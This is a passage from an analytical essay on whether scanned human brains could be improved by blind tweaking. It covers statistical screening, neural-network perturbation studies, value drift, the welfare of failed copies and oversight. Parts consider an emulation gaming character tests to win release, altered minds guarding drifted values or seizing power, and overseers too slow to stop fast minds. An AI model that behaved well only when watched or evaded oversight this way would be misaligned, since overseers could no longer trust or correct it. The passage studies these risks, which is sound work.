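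It is harder to estimate how much of the genome affects the brain, because a gene can affect many organs. Yao and colleagues needed 8,460 genes to tell all their mouse cell types apart, equal to more than a third of the mouse's protein-coding genes. That favours Hanson's picture of many interacting details. But with only 534 genes for transcription factors, the proteins that switch other genes on and off, a computer could place cells in the correct one of 338 subclasses about 94% of the time, compared with 98% using all 8,460. A small set of genes therefore seems enough to identify most kinds of cell, though identifying a cell takes much less information than building one.

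In his boldest argument, Smigrodzki guessed that 9 kB of genetic change might be enough to get from chimpanzee to human intelligence. Another member of the mailing list had put the figure at much less than 9 MB. Nine megabytes matches 1.2% of the genome, the share of single letters that differed between the two species in the draft chimpanzee genome published in 2005. Duplicated and rearranged stretches added another 2.7%, according to Scientific American's *Relative Distance*. *Human and chimp genome comparison* (2025) explains why the familiar claim of 98% similarity is wrong, and counting DNA that has no counterpart in the other species raises the difference above 10%.

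Smigrodzki could still be right despite these corrections, since most of the differences probably have nothing to do with intelligence. An early search for human DNA that had changed unusually fast found 49 regions, Scientific American reported. In the most extreme, 18 of 118 letters had changed. If all 49 were that long, they would hold about 1.4 kB. Nobody knows whether these regions account for human intelligence, but a guess of 9 kB is not absurd. Beckel-Mitchener, an official of the US BRAIN Initiative, told EMBS, a biomedical engineering society, that advanced human thinking probably depends on a relatively small number of changes in how active certain genes are.

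Hanson accepts much of this. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he said that chimpanzee and human brains have pretty much the same architecture. He thinks humans became somewhat better at watching others, imitating them and controlling fine movements, and so passed a threshold where culture could accumulate. He also thinks a person who grew up without culture would not be much cleverer than a chimpanzee. If so, we can learn little from the small genetic step about how to make an individual mind more intelligent.

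Even if Smigrodzki is right about the size of the step, a small change may be hard to find. Changing one number in an old computer game can give the player endless lives, but someone has to discover which number. Even after finding the change, engineers could not install the 9 kB in an emulation, because genes affect intelligence largely by changing how a brain grows, and an emulation begins as a finished adult brain. They would have to simulate a brain growing from the altered genes and then bring it up, which involves far more biology than copying an adult brain.

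### Which findings would settle it

The success of designed AI since 2016 favours Smigrodzki. Large networks with fairly simple learning rules now do much skilled intellectual work, although Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. Broad ability evidently does not require people to write enormous amounts of specialised code. The brain might still depend on specialised circuits, since evolution could have reached similar abilities by another route.

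Findings about the brain itself would be more decisive. Smigrodzki's view would be much stronger if one learning rule, with different settings, reproduced how both visual and prefrontal cortex learn, or if prefrontal cortex learned to see after an experimenter redirected visual input to it. Hanson's view would be stronger if detailed wiring maps showed that areas which look alike under a microscope follow different connection rules, especially if those rules were in place before the animal had any experience. Hanson has also said that an important difference in architecture between human brains and those of other primates would move him away from his view. Such a difference would suggest that a single large innovation can make a big difference to intelligence.

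Even if Smigrodzki is right, much of an emulated mind would remain opaque. In his AlphaGo comparison, the learning algorithm is short and the trained network is long, and a brain scan captures the equivalent of the trained network. But it would be easier to change how an emulation learns, because engineers would have had to write the cell models' rules for how synapses strengthen and weaken themselves. If the cortex uses much the same rules everywhere, improving them could help with many kinds of learning, although it would not rewrite what the person had already learned.

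An emulated brain is therefore easy to edit in some respects and very hard in others. The ratings below are rough, and two of them depend on neuroscience that nobody has done yet.

| What makes a system editable | Emulated brain | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers can inspect every part | Good | The emulator stores the state of every modelled cell and synapse |
| They can make an exact change and undo it | Good | They can alter one value and restore a backup |
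| They have readable source code | Poor | A scan resembles object code, and neuroscience supplies only partial notes |
| They can change the source and rebuild | Poor | They would have to simulate a brain's growth and then its upbringing |
| Parts have few, simple connections to other parts | Mixed | Signals near the senses and muscles are easier to separate than those in between |
| Knowledge is separate from processing | Poor | The same synapses do both |
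| One shared part serves many abilities | Unknown | A common learning rule would qualify, if the cortex has one |
| Repeated changes do not make it fragile | Unknown | Evolved brain systems show little rot, but nobody has tried editing them one synapse at a time |

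## Estimating what trial and error on parameters could gain

If trial and error can raise emulations far above human level, the second premise of the opacity argument is false. An experimenter would alter a copy, measure the result, and keep the change only if it helped, without needing to know why it worked.

### The search, step by step

Computer scientists call this kind of procedure an evolutionary algorithm. For emulations it would go roughly as follows.

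1. Experimenters choose which settings to vary. They cannot try 100 trillion synapses one at a time, so they pick settings that affect many at once, such as how quickly one type of synapse strengthens or how easily one class of neuron fires.
2. They load many copies of a scanned person from one saved state and alter the settings slightly in each, leaving some copies unaltered for comparison.
3. They give all the copies the same tests, such as learning an unfamiliar branch of mathematics.
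4. They keep the version that does best and archive the others.
5. They copy the winner, alter the new copies, and start again.

Even if all the cells in a subgroup share settings, there are many settings to adjust. The atlas of the adult human brain lists 3,313 subgroups of cells, so varying ten properties of each would give about 33,000 settings. The tests need the most care, because the search will improve whatever they measure, including skill at taking tests.

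Anna Salamon briefly made the case for such a search in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk at the AGI-11 conference in 2011. The talk was joint work with Carl Shulman, and MIRI (2014), the research institute where both had worked, released the transcript. Salamon accepts that the brain looks like "spaghetti code" and that nobody designed it for modular self-improvement. "Nonetheless," she adds, "if evolution can try variations, so can we." When a version works, its owners can copy it at once to all the available hardware.

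She considers two kinds of variation, biological and educational. A school could teach 1,000 copies of one student by 1,000 different methods and keep the copy that learned most. Opacity doesn't hinder this, since nobody modifies the brain, but the result is a very well-educated human. Only the biological variations could produce a mind outside the human range.

The comparison with evolution is weaker for direct changes to an emulation's parameters. The Transmitter's *The Brain in Theory: An Excerpt* explains that evolution changed how brains grow and never adjusted synapses directly. A growing brain can adjust to a mutation from the start, but a tweak to an emulation changes a brain that has already grown and learned under the old settings. Evolution's success therefore shows that blind variation can produce intelligence, but not that it works well on adult brains.

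Psychiatrist Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (Slate Star Codex, 2016) gives a more practical reason for optimism. Alexander compares tweaking to changing a web page's background colour, which people can usually do by trial and error without knowing the language the page is written in. Brain research today is slow partly because it is hard to experiment inside someone's head without killing them, and partly because governments would object. With emulations, researchers could run randomised trials on thousands of copies and reload any that died. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* lists similar advantages, including exactly repeatable runs and direct comparisons between components.

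Successful tweaks would also be profitable. A reader of Hanson's blog pointed out that if an altered emulation did the same work with 10% less computing power, it and its copies could take over an industry, and the researchers who found the tweak could charge for it indefinitely.

### Hanson's allowance for tweaks

Hanson expects most random changes to a brain to do harm, and he doubts that anyone will know enough to pick out the exceptions. He is probably right that most would do harm. But a search can succeed even if 99 changes in 100 do damage, as long as experimenters can identify the hundredth by testing, because they copy only that one. The gain depends mainly on how rare helpful changes are and how much each one adds.

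Hanson expects some useful tweaks to be found. He thinks that by the time 1,000 of them are available, along with scans of 1,000 people who compete for jobs, wages will have fallen to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware. This forecast is about wages, and a tweak can be useful to an employer without making anyone cleverer. One of Hanson's examples is a tweak that suppresses sexual desire. *Variations*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, predicts a burst of discoveries at the start, after which the range of feasible tweaks grows slowly and perhaps adds little value.

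The blogger Peter McCluskey, who reviewed Hanson's book in May 2016, reports that Hanson allows for fairly quick tweaks that at most double IQ before returns diminish. Hanson argues that this would barely affect his analysis. McCluskey found Hanson's reasons "somewhat plausible" but expected them to convince few sceptics.

It is hard to say what doubling someone's IQ would mean. Test designers set the average score at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so a score of 200 is 6.7 standard deviations above average and does not mean twice as much of anything. If scores followed a normal curve that far out, about one person in 77 billion would reach 200. Employers would scan brilliant people first, and doubling an IQ of 150 gives 300, a score that no test can measure.

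So the cap is well beyond anyone alive, though it sounds modest, and an emulation that reached it would count as AI+ by Chalmers's definition. This fits poorly with Hanson's expectation that almost all emulations will stay near the range of human psychological variation, unless he thinks few of them will get near the cap. If McCluskey reads him correctly, Hanson thinks blind tweaking would bring some gains and then stop helping, and that the economy would look much the same with or without those gains.

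### What simple changes have done so far

Nobody has tweaked an emulated brain, so the evidence comes from surgery, simulated circuits, drugs and natural differences between people.

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy, usually in children, by removing or disconnecting an entire cerebral hemisphere. In *The cognitive outcome of hemispherectomy in 71 children*, Pulsifer and colleagues (2004) found that IQ changed by less than 15 points in 34 of the 53 children with scores to compare. A program that lost half its code would not run, so brains are evidently much less fragile than the comparison with old software implies. But disease had usually damaged the lost hemisphere already, many of the children had low scores before the operation, and the remaining hemisphere had years to take over. These cases show that a young brain can survive an enormous change, but not that it can benefit from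 one. They also suggest that an altered emulation may need time to adjust, so experimenters who tested it on the first day might reject a good tweak.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, studied robustness in a much smaller system, a circuit that drives rhythmic stomach movements in crabs and lobsters. They simulated about 20 million versions of the circuit, each with a different combination of synaptic strengths and cell properties. About 20% produced a recognisable rhythm, and about 2% matched the rhythm of real animals on all the measures they used. Some of the matching versions had very different settings from one another.

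This result supports blind search less than it first appears to. If many settings work equally well, a small change will often be harmless, so experimenters can explore without wrecking every copy, but they learn nothing from changes that make no difference. The study also shows how many ways a circuit can do the same job, which provides little evidence about whether any setting would do it better.

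Stimulant drugs are closer to what the experimenters would do, since they make a simple chemical change to an adult brain. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts et al., 2020), which combined many trials, found that methylphenidate (Ritalin) improved performance by about 0.21 standard deviations overall and modafinil by 0.12, while amphetamine had no clear effect. An earlier meta-analysis by Ilieva, Hook and Farah (2015) found improvements of around 0.2 standard deviations in self-control and in memory after a short delay, and 0.45 in memory after a longer one. A gain of 0.2 standard deviations would be three points on an IQ scale, although these trials measured particular tasks and not general intelligence.

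Slate Star Codex argues that a simulated stimulant could do much better than a real one. Emulations have no heart to strain, experimenters could apply the effect to one brain region and spare the others, and an owner could reload any mind that became addicted. Pharmacologists are also limited to molecules that are safe to swallow and reach the brain, whereas an emulator could change any quantity it models. The drug trials are therefore a poor guide to how much the best possible tweak could gain, though they are a fair guide to typical early tweaks.

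In *Alexander on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that existing habits of mind usually have a function. Workers who take breaks are more productive, and this doesn't seem to depend much on how motivated they are. A wandering mind neglects the task at hand but may notice a hidden problem or an opportunity. A test that rewarded an hour of concentration would favour a tweak that removed both breaks and mind-wandering. Hanson concludes that it makes more sense to repair and repurpose the parts of a mind than to throw them out. His argument supports careful testing, but it leaves plenty of room for tweaks.

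The correlation between brain size and IQ gives a rough idea of what adding tissue might do. In a meta-analysis of 88 studies, Pietschnig and colleagues (2015) found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. One standard deviation of brain volume is roughly 10% among adults of the same sex, so if the whole correlation were causal, a brain 10% larger would raise IQ by 0.24 standard deviations, or 3.6 points. Extrapolating linearly to a brain twice the size gives 36 points, but this is far outside the data. Men's brains are also about a tenth larger than women's on average, with little or no difference in average IQ, so volume alone cannot explain much. And people with large brains grew up with them, whereas neurons added to an adult emulation would still need connections and then something to learn.

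### Why evolution left any gains to find

Evolution has had a long time to produce any simple change to the brain that would make people cleverer. Bostrom and Sandberg (2009), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, therefore argue that anyone who proposes an enhancement should explain why humans don't already have it, which they call the evolutionary optimality challenge. They accept three kinds of answer. The change may have had greater drawbacks in the past than it does now, it may serve our goals without improving reproductive fitness, or evolution may have had no way to produce it.

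Emulations make the first kind of answer easy for some changes. The brain is about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest, which was a heavy burden for people who often went hungry. A baby's head also has to fit through its mother's pelvis. An emulation has no skull, and its operator can buy more electricity. A search should therefore start with changes that these limits kept evolution from making, such as more neurons, more connections between distant areas, or higher firing rates. A larger or busier model would need more computing power, but an employer might gladly pay twice as much for a much better engineer.

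Other limits come from the nature of the task and would remain in software. A brain that changes its synapses faster learns sooner but also overwrites old memories sooner. A brain that needs less evidence to see a pattern will spot more real patterns but also imagine more false ones. Evolution has presumably set these tradeoffs quite well for our ancestors' lives. The best settings for a theoretical physicist may differ, so retuning would probably help, but the physicist would get worse at something else. The gain from retuning is therefore limited, whereas adding tissue might go on helping but is the hardest change to make in a finished brain.

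### What it takes to detect a small gain

Suppose a tweak raises scores on a difficult test by 0.1 standard deviations, which is 1.5 IQ points or about half the overall effect of methylphenidate. In a trial on ordinary people, the differences between one person and the next would hide a gain this small unless the trial was large. The standard formula for the number of subjects in each of two groups is

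*n* = 2(*z*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>/*d*<sup>2</sup>

Here *d* is the gain in standard deviations, *z*<sub>1</sub> is 1.96 if the researchers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when a tweak does nothing, and *z*<sub>2</sub> is 0.84 if they want an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. If *d* is 0.1, they need about 1,570 people in each group.

Emulations allow a better comparison. Experimenters can load the same saved state twice, alter one of the two copies, and compare their scores. They repeat this with saved states of other people. Differences between people now cancel out, and the number of pairs is

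*n* = 2(1 − *r*)(*z*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>/*d*<sup>2</sup>

where *r* is the correlation between the scores of the two copies in a pair. If *r* is 0.9, about 157 pairs are enough. That is 314 copies instead of 3,140 people. Experimenters who had scanned only one person could manage with a similar number, since two runs of the same mind differ by the same amount of luck, but they would learn only what the tweak does for that person.

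Even if the software replayed the same random numbers for both copies, *r* would probably stay below 1. Two unaltered copies with identical inputs would stay identical. But if brains are chaotic, as they probably are, even a tiny tweak would soon lead the altered copy to make different lucky guesses and have different lapses of attention. The two scores would then differ partly by chance, whatever the tweak did.

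A search has to test many candidates, and some useless ones will look beneficial by chance. Suppose experimenters try 1,000 tweaks, of which ten add 0.1 standard deviations and the rest do nothing. With 157 pairs for each tweak, they would find about eight of the ten. A 5% risk of a false alarm includes a 2.5% chance that a useless tweak looks beneficial, so they would also pick about 25 useless tweaks, which would make up three-quarters of the apparent improvements.

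The simplest correction divides the permitted risk by the number of tests, so each tweak has to pass at 0.005% instead of 5%. This raises *z*<sub>1</sub> to about 4.06 and the requirement to 480 pairs per tweak. One set of 480 unaltered copies can serve as the comparison for all 1,000 tweaks, so the whole screening takes about 480,000 copies. An alternative is to screen each tweak with 157 pairs and retest the thirty or so that pass, using fresh copies. This takes little more than a third as many copies but misses more of the real gains.

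Searches on artificial neural networks show how badly a search can mislead if its best results aren't retested. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a search that made 300 random changes to a network, kept the 20 that scored best on one set of questions, and tried those on a second set. On school mathematics problems, only a fifth of the 20 changes still helped on average, and the search found lasting improvements in 12 of the 18 models tested.

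Hundreds of thousands of copies may be affordable, but each has to run long enough to show the effect. A simulated stimulant should act within an hour, but a faster learning rate might take months to evaluate, because the test has to measure how much the copy knows at the end and whether it has forgotten anything important. If each of the 480,000 copies needs six subjective months, one round of screening uses 240,000 subjective years of computing. Running the copies faster does not reduce the total computing required, since faster copies use more computing per second.

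More hardware can shorten a round only by running more copies in parallel or running them faster. The rounds must run in sequence because each begins with the winner of the last. Twenty six-month rounds therefore take ten subjective years, however many copies take part. Shorter tests would reduce this time but might select minds that think quickly for an hour over minds that learn well for a decade. Ten subjective years is still short compared with a scientific career, and far shorter than the millions of years that evolution took.

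### Improving neural networks that nobody understands

Engineers have made artificial neural networks far more capable without being able to explain how the finished networks work, so opacity alone doesn't prevent improvement. But most of the progress came from training new networks from scratch. Engineers build a larger network or collect better data, choose a score, and run software that calculates which direction to adjust each connection to raise the score, repeating this an enormous number of times. Nobody can train an emulation from scratch when it is copied from an adult brain.

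If the makers of an emulation wanted good judgement or original research from it, they would also lack a score that a computer can calculate in a fraction of a second. In principle the emulator could calculate which way to adjust each synapse, but it would have to trace the effects through months of chaotic brain activity, in which tiny changes lead to very different results.

Recent experiments are closer to the case of emulations because they start with a finished network. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to all the weights (the numbers that set the strength of connections) of trained language models. They defined solution density as the probability that a random change raises the score on a task by at least a chosen margin. Solution density was close to zero in small models and rose steadily with size. For some tasks, most random changes to a large model improved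 its score.

Their search method is hardly more than guessing. It tries up to 5,000 random changes, keeps the 50 that do best on a small set of examples, and has those 50 altered models vote on each new question. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) write in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* that the largest reported gain was on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, where one model went from 10.8% to 63.6%.

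These findings are evidence against the idea that random changes to a complicated, opaque system must nearly always break it. When Gan and Isola trained small networks to continue simple curves, random changes produced useful variety only in the network that had learned from many kinds of curve. The changes had little effect on an untrained network, and gave no further benefit to one that had already mastered the single kind it would be tested on. Adult humans have also learned from a wide range of experience, which is some reason to expect their brains to behave like the large models.

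But across seven tasks, the changes that helped most with one tended to make the model worse at others. The best single altered model also did much worse than the vote of 50. Some of the gain came only from better formatting. On school mathematics problems, one model solved 12.3% of the questions after previously getting them wrong, but on another 19.0% it had already known the answer and now just gave it in the required format.

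Dufour and colleagues reproduced the gains, then got similar ones without changing the weights. They gave each version a fixed random preference for some words over others in its output, then selected and voted as before. On a set of competition mathematics problems, this raised one model's score from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for random changes to the weights with the same number of tries. Plain voting among the original model's varied answers reached 77.7%. The researchers conclude that variety, selection and voting are enough to explain the gains, though they tested language models only up to 7 billion parameters and do not rule out that larger ones have better versions close to their original weights.

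If that explanation is right, the experiments provide less evidence about improving a mind than they seem to. The equivalent for emulations would be to ask 50 slightly different copies of an engineer the same question and take the most common answer. A company could do that without altering anybody's brain, and it wouldn't make any single copy cleverer.

Evolution strategies are better evidence, because they produce one improved network instead of a committee. The method repeatedly makes a set of random changes, scores each altered network, and moves the original a small step in the average direction of the changes, counting the higher-scoring ones more. Nobody has to find out which parameters mattered. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) reports strong results from searching billions of parameters at once with this method. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) notes that 30 altered networks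 per step proved enough, although researchers had long assumed that each step would need thousands.

Evolution strategies can use thirty copies per step, compared with 480,000 in the screening example, because they do not try to establish which tweak works. They accept a noisy estimate of the right direction and rely on later steps to correct it. Emulation researchers could do the same, but they would need many steps, and a step that takes minutes with a language model might take weeks of subjective time with an emulation.

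The method also depends on earlier training. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) finds that evolution strategies need large populations to train a language model from scratch. It seems to take fairly little computation to bring out and sharpen abilities that a trained network already has, and much more to create new ones. Gan and Isola leave open how far beyond the original model their search could go, and their gains levelled off with more guesses and larger models. The comparable result for an emulated mathematician would be a person who is always at her best, which is valuable but still within the range of human ability.

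### Whether the gains add up

Even a reliable supply of small improvements might not add up to much, because tweaks interact. For example, a tweak that improves working memory may add almost nothing after one that improves attention, if poor attention was causing the poor memory. Two tweaks that each raise activity in the same region might help separately but cause seizures together.

With 1,000 useful tweaks there are 499,500 possible pairs, far too many to test one by one. Experimenters can avoid most of this work by trying each new tweak on the latest improved version instead of on the original person, so that they measure what it adds to the tweaks already adopted. However, they may reject a tweak that would have worked well with another tweak they have not found yet.

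The total depends heavily on how quickly the gains from successive tweaks shrink. If 100 tweaks each added 0.1 standard deviations and didn't interact, they would add ten standard deviations, or 150 IQ points. If each tweak added 1% less than the one before, 100 of them would add about 95 points, nearly doubling the score of someone who began at 100. If each added 10% less than the one before, the total could never exceed 15 points, no matter how many followed. Existing evidence on brains can't distinguish a 1% decline from a 10% decline, so it can't support a confident estimate of the total.

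Breeding experiments show that selection without understanding can keep producing gains for a long time. *Maize selection passes the century mark* (Moose, Dudley and Rocheford, 2004) reports that breeders in Illinois began selecting maize for oily kernels in 1896. After about 100 generations, they had raised the oil content from under 5% to around 20%, far above any plant in the original population. They did most of this before anyone could sequence a gene. Intelligence is a less promising target because it requires many abilities to work together, while a kernel can gain oil at the expense of starch. Each generation of maize also grew from altered genes, which an adult emulation cannot do.

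If experimenters started with an emulation of someone near the top of the human range, a gain of one or two standard deviations, far less than the maize breeders achieved, would probably produce a mind more capable than any human. The evidence from drugs, brain size and neural networks makes a gain of that size plausible. It gives much less support to the idea that tweaks could produce what Chalmers calls AI++, a mind as far beyond the cleverest human as humans are beyond mice.

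The case for evolutionary search only requires tweaks to produce minds somewhat better than humans at neuroscience. Those minds could then work out what the brain's parts do and choose later changes deliberately. If so, a limit on how much blind tweaking can improve minds would matter only if it were reached before tweaking produced such minds, or if the altered minds had lost the values or the sanity that made them worth improving.

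## Weighing the harm and loss of control that blind changes bring

An experimenter who doesn't know why a tweak improved an emulated person's memory doesn't know what else it did to them. The ignorance that slows improvement also makes each change hard to check for harm. Experimenters can still test ability, but values and mental health are much harder to test. They can find an improvement with one good test, but to rule out damage they would need a test for everything that matters about a person.

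### How selecting for ability can change values

Value drift is a gradual or unintended change in what a mind cares about. Nobody knows how to change a brain's abilities without affecting its values, so a tweak that sharpens someone's reasoning may also make them less patient or less kind.

Suppose that each tweak the experimenters adopt randomly raises or lowers compassion by 0.1 human standard deviations. Random shifts partly cancel, so the typical total after *n* tweaks is 0.1√*n*, or one standard deviation after 100 tweaks. But the shifts may not be random. A copy that cares less about others may get distracted less and score slightly higher, so the search would tend to keep it. If this bias lowers compassion by an average of only 0.05 standard deviations per tweak, 100 tweaks lower it by five standard deviations, a level found in about one person in 3.5 million. These numbers are invented,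 but over a long search, a small consistent bias does more damage than larger random shifts.

Tests of performance miss changes in motive because people can do excellent work from almost any motive. Emulations make some tests of character easier. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests exhaustive psychological testing, staged situations and direct observation of the software. Testers could load the same saved state thousands of times and offer each copy a different bribe, and no copy would remember the other offers.

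A clever copy might still guess the situation was staged. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine Emma, an emulation that a company develops by trial and error. Emma has a reason to behave well in tests if that will get her released, so the company repeatedly tricks her into thinking she has already escaped.

Even convincing tests can miss rare failures. If 480 copies all resist temptation, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/480, or 0.6%, by the usual statistical rule for a test with no failures. At that rate, if a million working copies faced the same temptation, about 6,000 might give in. The rule also applies only if the work resembles the tests, and a real chance to seize power is hard to stage.

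Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, point out that nobody can yet generally read the meaning of neural activity from recordings of neurons firing. They recommend a wide range of tests, from firing patterns to memory and social understanding, but call even a comprehensive set "necessary, but not sufficient". Their tests measure how closely an emulation matches the original person, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too. An improved copy is supposed to differ from the original, so experimenters would have to decide which differences were improvements and which were damage. Uploading may itself change someone's personality and goals, so Linssen and Koene suggest testing immediately afterwards, which would also give experimenters a baseline for later changes.

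How much value drift matters depends on its form. Emulations start with human values. One that came to care slightly less about music than about sport could still make room for both if it had plenty of resources. Losing a value altogether is worse. A mind that still wanted company and power but had lost its compassion might treat people worse than a mind with no interest in them.

### Waiting, stopping early and limiting access

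One remedy is to leave long gaps between rounds of the search, so that the winners of each round can work out how to make the next one disturb values less. This only works if the winners still want to protect the original values. A copy that has lost some compassion may work hard to preserve its new values instead. Unaltered copies of the original person would be more trustworthy checkers. They could run at the same speed as the altered copies and watch them for the months of subjective time that good tests take. After enough rounds, though, they would be judging minds more intelligent than their own.

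Experimenters could also stop altering the copies once they were somewhat cleverer than any human, and ask them to design an AI with carefully chosen goals. Fewer rounds mean less drift, but somebody has to set the limit in advance and keep to it when another round looks profitable. The altered minds would also be shaping the goals of a much more powerful system, so even slight drift could have large effects.

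Both remedies fail if anyone else with a scanned brain and enough hardware ignores them, so they need either a monopoly on emulation technology or strict regulation. A monopolist could choose cautious volunteers and enforce long gaps, but outsiders would have little chance of catching its mistakes or resisting it if it had bad intentions. Regulators would need a way to tell a blind search from ordinary business, which is difficult when both involve thousands of copies doing intellectual tasks on the same kind of hardware.

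In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) instead tentatively recommend open research and open-source software. They think openness would make emulation safer if the computers running it can be kept secure, but may be more dangerous if computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure. Openness protects against abuse by a few owners but gives up the protection a monopoly offers against carelessness by many. Good computer security helps with both problems, since someone who stole an emulation and the computing power to run it could carry out a search that no owner or regulator had approved.

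### What happens to the copies that go wrong

Shulman expects most experimental alterations to leave emulations cognitively impaired or mentally ill. In the earlier screening example, one round used 480,000 copies for six subjective months each. If half came out worse, 240,000 impaired minds would together live through 120,000 subjective years. Experimenters could prevent much of the suffering by halting the obviously ill copies on the first day, but they would first have to decide whether they were entitled to do so.

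Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. He thinks it is safest to assume that an emulation can suffer as much as the original. He told Live Science, for *Uploading the Mind*, that flawed early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations that "we have a duty to take care of". MercatorNet quotes his argument that if it is wrong to pull the plug on a biological human, it is wrong to do so to an emulation in the same condition. He warns that this could leave society with many emulated patients. Experimenters who damaged a copy with a tweak would have at least as strong a duty to care for it, since they would have taken the risk on purpose.

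This duty could have almost no effect on the search or could halt it, depending on what it forbids. If experimenters may delete failures, they can reuse the hardware at once, which Shulman considers essential to making such experiments feasible. If they may only pause the failures, they need storage but no computing power. If they have to keep the patients running indefinitely, each round in the example adds another 240,000. After 20 rounds, the patients would need ten times as much hardware as the experiment. Sandberg is unsure whether pausing would be acceptable while researchers try to make a better version.

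He also suggests that deleting an emulation may be less bad than an ordinary death if someone restores a backup, because only the memories since the backup are lost. This is fairly persuasive for a copy altered this morning, but less so for one that has spent six months with a different learning rate and become a different person.

Another possibility is to use virtual painkillers or leave out the pain system altogether, as Sandberg recommends for emulated animals. Bradley and Saad doubt that this would be enough for an emulation like Emma. During development, she would spend long periods in brain states far outside the human range, where neuroscientists could not reliably tell whether she was suffering. Disabling pain might also impair her in other ways, and her makers would have a commercial reason to remove the signs of suffering instead of the suffering itself. Sandberg hopes that asking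 emulations whether they are in pain will eventually tell us something about software suffering, but a copy's answers are less informative when a tweak may have changed how it responds.

The person who volunteers for the scan could agree to all this beforehand. People already join drug trials with unknown side effects, so consent isn't automatically worthless when nobody knows what a tweak will do. But a trial participant can usually withdraw, while a badly altered copy may no longer be able to understand that choice. Bradley and Saad add that consent at one stage doesn't guarantee consent later, after the mind has changed. They also argue that a happy life for the final version doesn't make up for what happened to the failed versions, which were different individuals and get none of the benefit.

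Doubting that software can feel anything doesn't remove the concern about harm. Bradley and Saad think it would be unreasonable, on current evidence, to give less than a 1% chance that Emma has moral interests comparable to a human's. At 1%, damaging 240,000 copies has the same expected harm as doing the same to 2,400 people for certain. Bradley and Saad don't judge the matter by expected harm alone, but they think a risk this large needs a justification.

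### Whether conscience slows the search or selects the searchers

These objections could cause delays if they became law. *The Interests of Digital Minds* notes that in the United Kingdom, every project that experiments on living vertebrates or cephalopods needs a licence. A similar rule for emulations could require experimenters to justify each series of tweaks and limit the number of copies. But the copies would start with little political power. Gizmodo reports the objection that impaired conscious software would have no political lobby and no representatives on any ethics committee.

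Without enforcement, who did the work would depend mostly on people's consciences. If scanning still destroys the brain, the first volunteers are likely to be unusually willing to take risks. Anyone who then runs a blind search on copies of themselves must also be willing to create many broken versions. People who object to that would drop out, and they may be the ones who would have worried most about value drift. Scanning the preserved brains of people who had died would widen the choice of volunteers, but it would not make the experimenters more careful.

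Competition makes the selection stronger. Shulman argues that rules in one country could impose large economic costs that countries without such rules could avoid. If restrictions slowed the doubling time of one country's emulation economy from four weeks to eight, an unrestricted country that started at the same size would be about 90 times larger after a year. Governments that saw this coming might repeal their restrictions. A company can make the same excuse, that less ethical rivals will win if it holds back. Bradley and Saad call this reasoning perversely self-fulfilling, since everyone reasoning that way creates the race. They are right about how the race starts, but one company cannot end it by dropping out.

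Shulman thinks that competition would eventually favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Such a group could test thousands of altered copies, keep the best and delete the rest without anyone objecting. It could also keep a successful tweak to itself, because its members would not sell pirated copies. Some people might join willingly. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that someone survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. People with that view might see being deleted and replaced by last night's backup as no worse than forgetting a day.

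Hanson disagrees in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He observes that teams and firms share values more than nations do, and he expects values to become harder to keep aligned as groups grow. A group that uses only brief copies of one central mind would also innovate less, since copies that adapt to different jobs cannot easily merge what they have learned. Making people more loyal to a group might make them less mentally agile. He thinks property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the gains with fewer drawbacks. Emulations could even agree before copying that a copy's life will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware.

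Hanson has the better argument about civilisation-sized superorganisms. But a search for tweaks needs only a few hundred thousand copies of someone who doesn't mind being deleted. Hanson accepts that copies of one highly trained worker would coordinate somewhat better than strangers, and his contracts could supply willing subjects even without a superorganism. He also doubts that values separate easily from the rest of a large mind, which is a reason to expect blind tweaks to cause more drift.

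The same loyalty could help enforce limits. Shulman imagines rival powers forming joint inspection teams from copies that each side trusts, and regularly restoring every inspector to a saved state so that experience cannot change its loyalties. But if a tweak had damaged an inspector's values before its state was saved, every restored copy would have the same fault. The inspectors should therefore be unaltered people with long records of good behaviour, whom others can trust without understanding their brains.

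### When a slower path is safer

Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation may be safer if researchers scan brains before they fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. They call this prediction weak and dependent on the scenario. It does not imply that altering those emulations blindly would be safe.

A planner comparing slow, blind improvement with faster improvement that engineers understand could start with the risk of each change. If every change has a probability *p* of causing serious harm that nobody catches in time, the chance of at least one such harm in *n* changes is

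1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

if the risks are independent. Twenty blind rounds with a 2% risk each give a 33% chance of disaster, while five well-understood redesigns with a 1% risk each give about 5%. Spreading the blind rounds over ten years instead of one leaves the 33% unchanged unless the extra time reduces *p*.

Extra time reduces *p* only if bad changes show up in behaviour before the next round builds on them, and someone is watching fast enough to notice. If the emulations run 1,000 times faster than humans, a subjective year of warning gives a human overseer about nine hours to act. The overseers also need the power to stop the altered minds. A backup can restore an earlier version of a mind, but it cannot undo what the altered version did or recall copies that it sent elsewhere. If a rival is searching without these precautions, waiting may let the rival get ahead.

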